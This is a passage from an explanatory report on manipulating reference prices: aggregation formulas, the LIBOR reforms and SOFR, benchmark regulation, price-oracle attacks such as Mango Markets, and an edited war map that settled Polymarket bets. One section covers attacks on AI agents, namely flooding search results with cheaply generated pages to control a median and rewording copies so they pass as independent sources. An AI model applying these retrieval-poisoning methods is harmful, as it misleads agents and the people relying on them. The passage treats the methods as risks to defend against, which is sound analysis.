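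Now suppose that changing a source by x costs c times the square of x. Raising the mean by 1 by changing a single source would mean raising that source by 11, at a cost of 121c. The least costly way is to raise all eleven sources by 1, which costs 11c. Moving the median by the same amount requires raising only six sources by 1, which costs 6c, so the mean is now harder to manipulate.

A trimmed mean that drops the three highest and three lowest figures falls between the two. With flat costs, the manipulator has to raise four sources by 5 each, because the formula discards three of them. With squared costs, the cheapest method is to raise eight sources by 1 each.

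| Cost of changing one source by x | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | F | 4F | 6F |
| c × x² | 11c | 8c | 6c |
| 12 + x² | 76.3 | 88.7 | 78.0 |

In the last row, where each alteration has both a fixed and a variable cost, the trimmed mean is the hardest to move. Dropping three figures from each end works better than dropping more or fewer.

Hernando-Veciana proves the general versions of these results. The mean resists best when there are no fixed costs and the variable cost rises ever more steeply with the size of the change. The median resists best when there are only fixed costs. If both matter, all the honest prices are identical and the fixed cost is large enough, the best formula is a trimmed mean that drops a share τ of the prices at each end:

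τ = ½ × (1 − M / A).

M and A are both costs of a change twice as large as the shift the manipulator wants. M is the cost per unit of making that change slightly larger, and A is the change's total cost divided by its size. In the last row of the table the change is 2, so M is 4 and A is (12 + 4) / 2 = 8. The formula gives 25 percent, close to three sources in eleven. If the fixed cost rises from 12 to 60, τ rises to about 44 percent, which is nearly a median.

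Traders in ordinary markets pay more the further they push a price. On a blockchain, very short loans can make a large push cheap, but securing the right place in the queue of transactions can be expensive. This difference may explain why traditional finance mostly uses means, while price oracles, which supply prices to contracts that run automatically on a blockchain, mostly use medians.

Sources that are harder to alter should also count for more. Suppose three of the eleven sources cost a flat 5 each to alter, and the other eight cost a flat 1 each. A manipulator can move an ordinary median for 6 by altering six of the eight. If the designer weights each source by its cost, the weights total 23, and the manipulator must alter sources with a combined weight of at least 12, which doubles the cost to 12.

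However, the designer has to know these costs, and a wrong guess can help the manipulator. A median protects less well than a mean against someone who can shift many sources slightly, as a Barclays trader tried to do in March 2007 when he asked several banks for low EURIBOR figures. Hernando-Veciana also assumes that honest prices are symmetrically spread, and does not consider how accurately each formula measures noisy but honest prices. A designer who expects little manipulation might reasonably give up some resistance to manipulation for accuracy.

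### Applying the results to AI agents

These economists did not study AI agents, so applying their results to agents is an inference. Suppose an agent looks up a figure on eleven web pages. An attacker who can edit a page can enter a very wrong number as easily as a slightly wrong one, so the flat-cost case seems the closest match. In that case, an agent that took the median of the eleven figures would be harder to mislead than one that averaged them.

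But the attacker may not need to edit existing pages. Language models can write plausible new ones cheaply, and if twelve of these join the eleven honest pages in the agent's search results, the attacker controls the median. Suppose breaking into an honest page costs 1,000 dollars and generating a new one costs 1 dollar. The cost of moving the median falls from 6,000 dollars to 12 dollars, plus the cost of getting the new pages into the results. Hernando-Veciana's analysis does not cover this attack because it takes the set of sources as given. That assumption fits LIBOR, which had a fixed panel of banks, but not the web, where anyone can add a page.

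An agent's operator could limit it to chosen sources or give some sources more weight, much as Hernando-Veciana recommends for prices that are costly to manipulate. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) reports that weighting 120 health documents by type of source raised the precision of the top five search results from 0.48 to 0.72. But the documents in this test had labels that identified the poor sources, and a real attacker would try to obtain a better label.

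Many agents do not calculate a median or mean. *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer* (Li, Padman and Krishnan, 2026) studied questions from transplant patients, using handbooks from several institutions, and found that a system's answer to the same question could change with the handbook it retrieved. An attacker who knows which source such a system will retrieve needs to alter only that one, however many others are correct.

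If a model does see several conflicting sources, it may give too much weight to repetition. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 openly downloadable models two tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or product. When each claim appeared in only one table, the models generally preferred claims from a government agency or a newspaper to claims from an individual or a social media user. All 13 models switched to the social media claim when the researchers repeated its table.

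They tested whether the models were counting sources or reacting to repeated text:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Two tables, from two different users | 34 |
| Two tables, both from the same user | 30 |
| One table, naming two users | 6 |

Repeating one user's claim affected the models almost as much as adding a second user, so an attacker targeting these models would not need to invent a second source. Naming a second user without repeating the table had little effect. Telling the models to judge credibility and ignore repetition usually did not restore their original preference. However, the models had to choose immediately between fixed answers, and newer models that reason before answering may do better.

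### Copies are not extra votes

The cost of moving a median also depends on the number of independent origins behind the figures, which may be much smaller than the number of pages. If all eleven pages copy their figure from one database, an attacker who alters that database changes all eleven, and moving the median costs F instead of 6F.

An agent cannot always work out that number by reading the pages. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, gives a simple proof. Suppose a statement is equally likely to be true or false, and two reports, each right 70 percent of the time, both call it true. If the second report is a copy of the first, the chance that they are right is still 70 percent. If the reports are independent, the chance is

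0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 84.5 percent.

The words are the same in both cases, so any rule based only on the words will get at least one case wrong. The agent also needs provenance, the record of where the data came from, who changed it and when.

Several readings of one source can still help a little, because one reader may catch what another missed. Bara calculates how many independent reports m related ones are worth:

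effective number = m / (1 + ρ × (m − 1)).

Here ρ is the correlation between the reports' errors. If ρ is 0, every report counts in full, and if it is 1, all the reports together count as one. The formula assumes that the reports are equally accurate and that their errors are equally correlated and follow a bell curve.

Bara tested this with a small language model that estimated revenue from invented company memos. With one reading of a memo, a range meant to contain the true figure 95 percent of the time did so 94 percent of the time. Combining 32 readings of the same memo as if they were independent made the range far too narrow, and it contained the true figure only 26 percent of the time. With 16 readings of 16 independent memos, the range contained the true figure 93 percent of the time.

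The readings also shared mistakes, because the same model tended to misread a memo the same way each time. Bara's measurements imply a ρ of about 0.81, so 32 readings provide only about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

Software that looks for similar wording did not reliably count distinct sources. In a separate test, Bara changed the style of the explanations attached to the estimates, and the software's count changed by 1.4 on average. Raising the true number of sources from one to four changed the count by only 0.04. An attacker could therefore make copies look independent by rewording them. The experiment used one small model, one kind of document and a deliberately artificial change of style, so the figures may not apply to other systems.

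Provenance records help only if they are complete and accurate. Two databases with separate histories may both depend on a source that neither lists. Once agents give more weight to independent sources, attackers also have a reason to hide what their sources have in common.

### Asking several AI models

Models from different developers may not catch one another's mistakes, because they often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers.

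AI models' forecasting errors are also correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. By Bara's formula, three forecasts with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

A majority vote can do worse than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of fifteen models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote did not always select it.

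These three studies measured mistakes that models made when nobody had corrupted their sources. They suggest that a group of models provides fewer independent votes than it has members, but they do not show how often different models would accept the same false figure. If several agents look up a payment limit in the same altered table, they are likely to apply the same false limit, even if their models' own errors are unrelated.

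## What benchmark reform changed and whether it worked

After Barclays settled in June 2012, the British government had to decide whether to repair LIBOR or scrap it. It asked Martin Wheatley, a senior official at the FSA, to review the rate. In September he reported that LIBOR was broken but "not beyond repair", according to HM Treasury's *Independent review into LIBOR published*. The government followed his advice, and international regulators drew up standards for other benchmarks. Less than five years later, the FCA told markets to prepare for LIBOR's end.

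### The repair of LIBOR

Clifford Chance's *The Wheatley Review on LIBOR* (2012) lists Wheatley's main proposals. Submitting rates for LIBOR and administering it would become regulated activities, and a new administrator would replace the British Bankers' Association. Banks would immediately follow new submission guidelines. LIBOR would end for some currencies and borrowing periods, and more banks would join the panels, with regulation to compel them if necessary. HM Treasury announced that the government accepted all of his recommendations.

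The British Bankers' Association had been a weak supervisor. It could alert the authorities to inaccurate figures but could not penalise a bank, and bankers sat on its board (Gandhi, Golez and colleagues, 2018, *Financial market misconduct and public enforcement*). The new administrator, part of the exchange company ICE, answered to the FCA. Each bank had to name one person accountable for its submissions and keep records for audit.

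The number of LIBOR rates fell from 150 to 35, covering five currencies and seven borrowing periods. Banks no longer had to estimate what they would pay to borrow Danish kroner for eleven months, a loan they might never take out. Under the new guidelines, submitters were to rely on their own transactions first, then on related markets, and on judgement last. But banks still had to state the rate at which they could borrow, so a submission that wasn't based on an actual loan was still an opinion.

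The Financial Services Act 2012 made manipulating a benchmark a crime, as KPMG's *Future of UK benchmarks regulation* (2026) recounts. The offence covers false or misleading statements made in setting a benchmark, as well as conduct that may affect the benchmark by creating a false impression of a price or interest rate. A bank that borrowed at an inflated rate to influence other banks' estimates could therefore commit the offence without submitting a false figure. Prosecutors could not use the new law against the LIBOR traders, because it did not apply to earlier conduct.

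### The IOSCO Principles

In July 2013 IOSCO published 19 principles for financial benchmarks. They cover governance, accountability, and the quality of the benchmark and its method. Several address weaknesses that the World Bank's *Doing Business* ranking also had, although the principles did not apply to it.

| Subject | What the administrator should do | Earlier weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Answer for every stage, including work it gives to other firms | LIBOR's administrator could not penalise banks |
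| Conflicts of interest | Identify, disclose and manage them | Barclays' traders asked submitters for convenient figures |
| Data | Base the benchmark on an active market with real transactions | Banks estimated rates for loans they had not taken |
| Changes of method | Explain important changes and consult users first | The World Bank introduced a new scoring method late in the cycle |
| Records | Keep inputs and the reasons for judgements for five years | The World Bank kept backups of its final spreadsheet for 90 days |
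| Audit | Have an independent auditor check compliance | World Bank managers approved none of 112 late changes in writing |

The principle on data lets an administrator use quotes or expert judgement instead of transactions when trading is thin. The administrator should publish the order in which it uses different inputs and explain how much judgement went into each result. A strict transaction rule would have left many benchmarks without a value on quiet days. But allowing judgement means that a benchmark can comply with the principles and still depend partly on opinion.

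IOSCO later reviewed how far a sample of administrators had adopted the principles. It found that the market had reacted significantly to them, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO reports on review of implementation of Principles for Financial Benchmarks* (2015). This is evidence that administrators changed their procedures, which is easier to establish than a fall in manipulation.

### From voluntary standards to law

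The IOSCO principles are voluntary. The European Union turned much of their content into law with its 2016 Benchmarks Regulation, which applied from 1 January 2018. The United Kingdom kept the regulation after leaving the EU. The regulation covered any index that determined payments under a financial contract, set the value of a financial instrument, or measured a fund's performance to calculate fees. Administrators had to follow detailed rules on governance, conflicts of interest, input data and disclosure of their methods. Banks and fund managers could use only benchmarks from approved administrators, although long transitional periods delayed this rule for foreign benchmarks.

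HM Treasury's *Future regulatory regime for benchmarks and benchmark administrators* (2025) describes the tiers in the British version. A benchmark can count as significant if contracts worth at least 50 billion euros refer to it, and as critical if those contracts are worth at least 500 billion. A smaller benchmark can also qualify if it has few substitutes and its failure would do serious harm. The higher tiers have stricter requirements, and regulators can compel banks to keep submitting to a critical benchmark for a limited time.

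HM Treasury, assessing the government's own rules, judges that the regulation achieved many of its aims, including high standards and an orderly move away from LIBOR. The regulation arrived after the largest fines and after regulators had announced that LIBOR would probably end, so simply comparing the years before and after 2018 could not isolate its effect.

### A longer window for the currency fix

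In February 2015 the administrator of the 4 pm currency fix widened the measurement window from one minute to five. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the largest economies, had recommended a wider window in 2014.

The fix is a median of prices sampled during the window. To control the median by buying heavily, a dealer must keep the price up for about half the window, which means 30 seconds in the old one-minute window and 150 seconds in the new five-minute one. Other traders therefore have five times as long to notice the high price and sell.

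The longer window does not stop dealers from sharing their clients' orders, and a group with enough orders can keep buying for five minutes. A bank that has promised a client the fix also faces more price changes while it trades. The Financial Stability Board therefore also recommended that banks charge openly for such orders. A bank that earns a fee has less need to profit from the difference between the price it pays and the fix.

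Britain extended its LIBOR rules to the 4 pm fix and six other benchmarks in April 2015. When HM Treasury consulted on the extension, respondents largely agreed with its analysis that the costs would fall on regulators, administrators and submitters.

### Did enforcement stop the LIBOR manipulation?

Regulators had been investigating banks for years before LIBOR's rules changed much in 2013. Gandhi and colleagues used this delay to test whether the threat of punishment had already reduced manipulation. They studied submissions from 2001 to 2012 in dollars, sterling, yen and Swiss francs, for borrowing periods of one, three and six months.

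They could not see the banks' trading positions, so they inferred them from share prices. If a bank's shares tended to rise when LIBOR rose, after allowing for general market movements and the bank's credit risk, they treated the bank as likely to gain from a high LIBOR. They estimated this exposure from 26 weeks of data at a time and then tested whether it predicted the bank's average submission in the following month:

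next month's submission = a + λ × exposure + other influences.

LIBOR's rules barred banks from considering their trading interests, so λ should be zero for an honest bank. The other influences included the bank's size, the volatility of its shares and the price of insuring its debt. The model also accounted for lasting differences between banks and for events that affected the whole panel in a given month.

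Over the full period, a bank whose exposure was one standard deviation higher submitted a rate about 0.07 basis points higher the next month. This link between exposure and submissions was almost three times as strong for three-month dollar LIBOR, on which the most derivatives depended, as for the other rates. The researchers found understatement to protect a bank's reputation only among the weakest banks in times of distress.

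| Banks and period | Estimated λ | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| All banks, before 2011 | 0.033 | Yes |
| All banks, 2011 and 2012 | Close to zero | No |
| The five banks with the largest fines, before 2011 | 0.059 | Yes |
| Other banks, before 2011 | 0.017 | No |

The five banks do not include Rabobank, which also paid a large fine but had no traded shares. After 2010, neither group showed a significant link. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the threat of large penalties and lost reputation can deter misconduct even without changing how a benchmark works.

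They also estimated that the five banks gained $15.4 billion in market value between 2001 and 2010, $4.15 billion from their own attempts at manipulation and the rest from other banks' manipulation. The five banks' penalties came to about $7.2 billion. On these estimates, a bank that foresaw the fines would have expected to lose by manipulating LIBOR itself, but the group as a whole gained about twice what it paid.

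Share prices are a crude guide to trading positions. For any one rate, only 6 to 10 percent of the exposure estimates were significant at the 5 percent level, and chance alone would produce about 5 percent. More than half the estimates changed sign within three months. Balance-sheet data from five banks also changed sign often, which gives the method some support, but the researchers say the method cannot establish whether a particular bank was manipulating LIBOR at a particular time. The study found no significant manipulation by banks outside the five before 2011 either, so it offers little evidence that enforcement changed their behaviour.

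Publicity alone probably doesn't explain the decline. The *Wall Street Journal* questioned LIBOR in April 2008, but the FSA found that Barclays' traders kept requesting figures until May 2009. The effect of publicity about punishment is harder to separate from the effect of enforcement, because many people learned the scale of the investigations from a newspaper report in March 2011. The first bank did not settle until June 2012, so any deterrent effect in 2011 came from the expectation of penalties.

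The decline may also have begun earlier. In Youle's figures for the bunching test, the shortage of submissions just below LIBOR's lower cut-off had almost disappeared by the period that began in October 2009. Gandhi and colleagues compared only the years before and after the end of 2010, so their main result cannot date the change more precisely. An early decline would fit either a response to the investigations, which had started in 2008, or the end of the financial panic.

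Changed market conditions could also have affected the measurement. The study expressed each submission relative to the spread of the panel's submissions that month, which grew steadily after 2009. A shift of 0.07 basis points is 3.5 percent of a two-basis-point spread but about 1.2 percent of a six-basis-point spread. The estimated link could therefore have weakened even if traders still moved submissions by the same amount.

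Enforcement remains the most plausible main cause, because the people known to have made requests thought nobody would object, and the investigations gave them a strong reason to stop. The study cannot show how long such a deterrent lasts, and its data end in 2012, too early to assess whether the later rules worked.

### Why LIBOR was replaced after its repair

The loans that LIBOR was supposed to measure remained scarce after its governance improved. In July 2017 Andrew Bailey, then head of the FCA, gave an example from one currency and borrowing period. About a dozen banks submitted a rate every working day, making roughly 3,000 submissions in 2016, but they made only fifteen transactions that year of a size that might qualify.

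The banks disliked this arrangement. Submitting earned them little, and each estimate exposed them to the kind of investigation that had just cost them billions. Bailey said the FCA had asked them to keep submitting until the end of 2021 but would not persuade or compel them after that. Forcing the banks to continue would not have made their estimates easier to check, because a regulator cannot order banks to lend to one another for three months just to produce data.

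The repair had made false submissions riskier, but it had not solved the problem of the thin market that Duffie and Stein described.

### How SOFR is calculated

The main replacement for dollar LIBOR is the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, or SOFR. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates it from overnight loans backed by US government bonds. In such a loan, the borrower sells bonds and agrees to buy them back the next day for slightly more. If a borrower sells bonds for 10,000,000 dollars and buys them back for 10,001,200, the annual interest rate is

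(1,200 / 10,000,000) × 360 = 4.32 percent.

The New York Fed collects these transactions from a clearing bank and a clearing house. It removes some of the loans with the lowest rates, because a lender who badly wants a particular bond may accept less interest to get hold of it. It then sorts the remaining loans by rate and takes the median by volume, which is the rate at which the running total reaches half of all the money lent. It publishes the result the next morning. In this simplified example, SOFR is 4.31 percent:

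| Rate (percent) | Amount lent (billion dollars) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 4.28 | 100 | 100 |
| 4.30 | 300 | 400 |
| 4.31 | 400 | 800 |
| 4.40 | 200 | 1,000 |

A manipulator would have to add more than 600 billion dollars of loans at 4.40 percent to lift this median to that rate. Actual loans are spread over many more rates, so a shift of one basis point would take much less borrowing, but still a large amount, since the real loans behind SOFR now exceed a trillion dollars a day. The trades also leave records of what each party paid, although proving why someone traded would be as difficult as in the currency cases.

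SOFR covers a single night, whereas LIBOR gave the rate for a whole borrowing period in advance. A three-month contract therefore usually compounds the daily rates. If r₁ is the first rate, n₁ the number of days for which it applies, and D the total number of days, the rate for the period is

R = (360 / D) × [(1 + r₁n₁/360) × (1 + r₂n₂/360) × … − 1].

Compounding makes it less profitable to distort one day's figure. Over 90 days, someone would have to move a single day's rate by about 90 basis points to move the final result by one basis point. Compounding also smooths out genuine disturbances. On 17 September 2019 a shortage of cash pushed SOFR from 2.43 to 5.25 percent, but a one-day jump of that size adds only about three basis points to a three-month rate. However, borrowers learn the exact interest only near the end of the period.

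### Moving the old contracts

Many contracts had clauses for days when LIBOR was not published, but these were written for short interruptions. Some clauses required the parties to ask several banks for quotes, which banks were unlikely to give once LIBOR had ended. Others required them to reuse the last published figure, which would have turned a variable-rate loan into a fixed-rate one.

The derivatives industry wrote a standard fallback clause, a term that names a replacement rate in advance. When two firms both signed a common protocol, they in effect amended all their existing contracts with each other at once. The clause replaced dollar LIBOR with compounded SOFR plus a fixed margin to make up for LIBOR usually being higher. The margin was the median difference between the two rates over the previous five years, which for three-month LIBOR was 0.26161 percentage points. Under the same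 formula, a borrower who had paid three-month LIBOR plus 2 percent would pay compounded SOFR plus about 2.26 percent.

Some contracts were hard to amend because hundreds of bondholders had to consent. In March 2022, Congress passed a law that inserted a rate based on SOFR into American contracts without a workable fallback. In Britain, Parliament gave the FCA power to require a new method of calculating LIBOR. After the panel banks stopped submitting rates, the administrator kept publishing some LIBOR rates under the old name, but calculated them as a replacement rate plus a fixed margin. Contracts that referred to those rates therefore continued to work, although the definition of the rates had changed completely. The dollar version of this "synthetic LIBOR" ended in September 2024.

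### What the reforms cost

Tighter rules discouraged banks from contributing to benchmarks. The EURIBOR panel shrank from more than 40 banks to about 20 in the years after the scandal. With fewer banks, each submission has more weight in the average, so a reform meant to protect a benchmark can make it easier for one bank to manipulate the rate. Replacing LIBOR was also expensive, because banks, funds and companies had to find every contract that named it, agree on a substitute and change their software.

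Some lenders also lost a useful measure of banks' credit risk. SOFR is based on loans secured by government bonds, and the rates on these loans can fall in a crisis as investors look for safety. In March 2020, three-month dollar LIBOR rose while SOFR fell almost to zero. Banks with loans tied to SOFR earned less as their own funding came under strain, although their borrowers benefited.

SOFR Academy's *Submission to His Majesty's Treasury Consultation on the Future Regulatory Regime* argues that separate benchmarks for banks' credit risk should supplement the new rates. SOFR Academy has an interest in promoting such benchmarks, but it is right that the new rates don't measure this risk. Such benchmarks are hard to build because banks still make few unsecured loans to each other. Bloomberg published one for several years and withdrew it in November 2024, after IOSCO had warned that some LIBOR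 substitutes, like LIBOR itself, relied on too few transactions for the number of contracts tied to them.

Some benchmarks have continued to rely on judgement since the reforms. EURIBOR survived because its administrator adopted a new method in 2019 that prioritised real loans. Banks could still use their own models and judgement when they lacked suitable transactions, until the administrator phased out that option in 2024. In some commodity markets, specialist reporters still decide which bids and trades best represent the day's price.

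### Narrower rules in the European Union

Lawmakers are now reducing the number of benchmarks they regulate. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/914* (2025) states that the original rules disproportionately burdened administrators of small benchmarks, who had to meet detailed requirements even if few people used their figures. The changes took effect on 1 January 2026.

The main rules now apply to critical and significant benchmarks and to two types of climate benchmark with official EU labels. A benchmark is significant if its use in the EU, including all its variants, reaches 50 billion euros. A national authority can also designate a smaller benchmark that matters greatly to its country. Some commodity benchmarks stay in scope at lower levels of use if most of their data come from firms that financial regulators do not supervise. Other EU administrators can opt in if use of their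 benchmark exceeds 20 billion euros, according to Ashurst's *EU reduces scope of Benchmarks Regulation* (2025).

Administrators must monitor the use of their benchmarks and notify a regulator when a benchmark reaches the threshold. FX News Group's *Danish regulator receives notification of CIBOR as significant benchmark* reports, for example, that use of the Danish interbank rate CIBOR passed 50 billion euros, so the rate remains under supervision. If the administrator of a significant benchmark breaks the rules, regulators can issue a public warning. Supervised firms must then stop using the benchmark in new contracts and look for a replacement in existing ones.

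The threshold depends on how much a benchmark is used, which may be hard to measure. Benchmark administrators told HM Treasury that they had difficulty calculating this, since contracts can refer to a published figure without the administrator's knowledge. If an administrator fails to report that its benchmark has reached the threshold, EU regulators can declare that it has, but they need clear grounds.

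### The British plan in late 2026

In December 2025 HM Treasury proposed replacing the United Kingdom's benchmark regulation with a Specified Authorised Benchmarks Regime, under which it would designate particular benchmarks or administrators on the FCA's advice. The existing rules covered millions of benchmarks and about 45 domestic administrators. HM Treasury expected the number of administrators to fall by up to 80 to 90 percent, which would leave roughly five to nine.

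HM Treasury's two main reasons were that the rules imposed costs out of proportion to the risks of most benchmarks and that they put British administrators at a disadvantage. British firms could use foreign benchmarks that faced much lighter regulation, because the UK's rules for overseas administrators had never come into force. After the EU's changes, Britain would be the only jurisdiction that regulated every benchmark produced within it.

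A benchmark would qualify for designation if it had few practical substitutes and its sudden end or unreliable data would seriously harm the financial system, consumers or the market it measured. An administrator could also qualify based on the combined importance of its benchmarks. There would be no fixed threshold and no right to opt in, and firms would no longer have to choose benchmarks from an official register.

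The derivatives trade body ISDA (2026) and three other industry groups supported the aim. In its response, CMCE (2026), the Commodity Markets Council Europe warned that removing the separate rules for commodity benchmarks and relying on qualitative criteria alone could undermine internationally recognised standards and create uncertainty.

In its consultation response of 26 November 2026, HM Treasury confirmed that it would regulate only designated benchmarks or administrators, according to RecoupIQ's *Treasury narrows 2018 benchmark rules, contracts need a check* (2026). Investment Week's *Nine in ten benchmark administrators set to fall outside of FCA's remit* (2026) reported that 90 percent of administrators would fall outside the new regime. The existing rules apply until the government replaces them, and HM Treasury has not yet designated the benchmarks that will stay regulated.

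Concentrating on the most important benchmarks makes sense for preventing a systemic crisis, but manipulation can be profitable on a much smaller scale, as Zhang's example of a regional gas index shows. HM Treasury's criteria would allow it to designate a benchmark that dominates one small market if the benchmark's failure would do serious enough harm. Users of undesignated benchmarks would have to judge for themselves whether the administrator checks its data and manages its conflicts of interest.

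## Attacks on the price feeds of automated contracts

When LIBOR proved unreliable, banks and their clients had years to amend the contracts tied to it. A contract that runs as software allows no such delay, because it reads a value and moves money, often before anyone has looked at the value. Several attacks since 2022 show the risks of letting software act on reference data without human review.

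### Price oracles, collateral and liquidation

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds assets and transfers them when certain conditions are met. The program cannot access prices outside the ledger, so it relies on a price oracle, a feed that supplies them. Some oracles report prices from ordinary exchanges, while others read the price from a pool of assets on the blockchain itself. Hernando-Veciana notes the FCA's warning that errors in a feed "can instantly impact downstream applications".

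Lending is one of the main uses of automated contracts. No court enforces these loans, so borrowers must deposit collateral, which the lender can keep if they don't repay. Suppose a borrower deposits 1,000 tokens worth 10 dollars each. The contract lends up to 70 percent of the collateral's value, and the borrower takes 6,000 dollars. If the token falls below 7.50 dollars, the loan exceeds 80 percent of the collateral's value. The contract then lets anyone repay the loan in exchange for collateral worth 5 percent more than the repayment. This automatic liquidation protects lenders by closing the loan while the collateral still covers it.

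An attacker can profit by pushing the price up or down. If someone pushes the oracle's price up to 100 dollars, the same tokens support a loan of 70,000 dollars. The borrower can take the money and abandon tokens worth 10,000 dollars. If someone pushes the price down to 7 dollars, a liquidator can repay the 6,000 dollars and receive 900 tokens. The contract values them at 6,300 dollars, but they are worth 9,000.

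Moving the price can be cheap when the oracle reads it from a single pool. The simplest pools keep the number of tokens multiplied by the number of dollars constant, and the price is the dollars divided by the tokens. A pool with 1 million tokens and 1 million dollars therefore has a price of 1 dollar. If a buyer adds another million dollars, the pool must be left with 500,000 tokens, and the price becomes

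2,000,000 / 500,000 = 4 dollars.

The buyer can then sell the tokens back and recover the million dollars, minus fees. If the pool charges 0.3 percent on each trade, the round trip costs about 6,000 dollars. The buyer does not need to own the million, because a flash loan lets a borrower take out and repay the money within a single transaction. The blockchain processes that whole transaction as one step, so nobody else can trade at the inflated price before the buyer sells, as they can when a dealer buys euros to push up the 4 pm currency fix.

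### The Mango Markets case

Mango Markets was a trading and lending platform on a blockchain. Its token, MNGO, had little trading volume, so a determined buyer could move the price a long way. In October 2022, the trader Avraham Eisenberg put about 10 million dollars into two Mango accounts. He used one to sell a large number of MNGO perpetuals to the other. Perpetuals are contracts that have no expiry date and gain or lose value with the token's price. At this point he had no overall bet on the price, since one account would lose whatever the other gained.

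He then bought MNGO itself on the outside exchanges that supplied prices to Mango's oracle. The price rose more than tenfold in about half an hour. Mango's software revalued the perpetuals and counted the buying account's paper profit as collateral. In round figures, an account that had bought 400 million perpetuals at 4 cents would show a profit at 54 cents of

400,000,000 × (0.54 − 0.04) = 200,000,000 dollars.

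The selling account had an equal loss, but Eisenberg could abandon it. He borrowed against the profit in the other account and withdrew assets that other users had deposited. Hernando-Veciana puts the withdrawals at over $116 million. The price of MNGO then fell back, and the collateral no longer covered the loans.

The oracle worked correctly, reporting prices at which people had traded MNGO. The weakness was in Mango's design, which valued collateral in a thinly traded token as if the platform could sell a huge amount of it at the reported price.

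Mango's operators paused the platform, but the assets were already gone. Eisenberg, who said his actions were legal, later returned 67 million dollars under a settlement, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*.

Hernando-Veciana cites an estimate by the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis that 41 oracle attacks cost automated finance platforms 403.2 million dollars in 2022. If that estimate counts the Mango attack at 116 million, it made up 29 percent of the total, and the other 40 attacks averaged about 7 million. The 2022 total is a poor guide to losses in 2026 because it depends so much on one attack.

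### Whether the rules permitted the trades

In 2024 a New York jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. The US Department of Justice called this its first case of open-market manipulation involving a cryptocurrency. On 23 May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud. He vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district. Prosecutors could still choose to retry him on those two charges, as Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reported.

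Eisenberg said in his defence that he had used a "successful and legal trading strategy", according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. Mango had no terms of service that forbade what he did. The prosecutors argued that by pressing the "borrow" button he had created the impression that his collateral was valuable. The judge replied that the platform had measured the collateral's value itself, so Eisenberg had made no false statement. He also found no evidence that pressing the button committed a user to repay.

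Prosecutors appealed. In a filing on 22 December 2025, they argued that the word "borrow" plainly implies an intention to repay. They added that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they repaid. In their view, the software was no different from a bank's automated system for approving loans, because people controlled it and could change or pause it. The appeal still appears to be pending, so the judge's May 2025 decision remains the latest ruling.

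The argument that the code allowed the trades has limits even if the acquittal survives. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that the judge did not consider Mango's lack of rules relevant to trades on other platforms, where he assessed the alleged manipulation of MNGO's price by its effect on the wider market. Even if a platform's lack of rules leaves its own users unprotected, it does not permit them to manipulate prices elsewhere.

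A similar defence succeeded in November 2026, in a case that did not involve an oracle. Two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, had made about $25 million in 12 seconds by exploiting automated traders on the Ethereum blockchain. Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them of fraud and money laundering because the government had not proved that they made a material misrepresentation. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) reports that she compared the case to Mango and described Ethereum as a "highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". She did not decide whether the brothers had behaved morally or committed some other crime.

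Prosecutors lost the American LIBOR appeal because LIBOR was defined so loosely that several answers could be true. Proving that a Mango user had lied was even harder, because users did not have to state an answer at all.

### Bets settled on a map and a thermometer

A prediction market sells contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Polymarket, one of the largest, settles many of them using an outside source, such as a map or a weather station. A bettor who can alter the source can win without changing the event.

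In November 2025, Polymarket users had bet 1.3 million dollars on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by the middle of the month, according to investingLive (2025). The contract depended on a daily map from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research organisation. Shortly before the deadline, somebody edited the map to show Russian control of an important intersection. Some bettors stood to profit by up to 33,000 percent, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*.

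The ISW said the edit was unauthorised and had been removed before the next day's updates began, according to NV's *Unauthorized edit to Ukraine frontline map triggers massive betting payout* (2025). The payout stood. Under a later contract on the same intersection, reproduced by the market-data site Struct, the map only had to shade "any part" of the intersection red by the deadline for Russia to count as having captured it, even if Russia later lost control. Polymarket lets users dispute a proposed result, but a reviewer who applied such wording literally would have had little reason to reject the result.

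The false edit is therefore established, and the ISW removed an employee, but the motive remains unproven. In *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*, 404 Media inferred from the timing that someone had invented the advance to win a bet, but nobody has publicly proved that the person who made the edit placed a bet or shared in the winnings.

The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) had not designed its map for this use. It later stated that the map does not show the battlefield in real time and that its staff may revise changes during the working day. The ISW now displays one notice while editing is under way and another when the day's map is final. A contract could wait for the second notice if its author wrote that condition into the terms. Meduza (2025) reported that DeepState, a Ukrainian project that also maps the war, objected to Polymarket's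 use of its data. A publisher may have no control over whether people bet on its figures, even though the bets give outsiders a reason to tamper with them.
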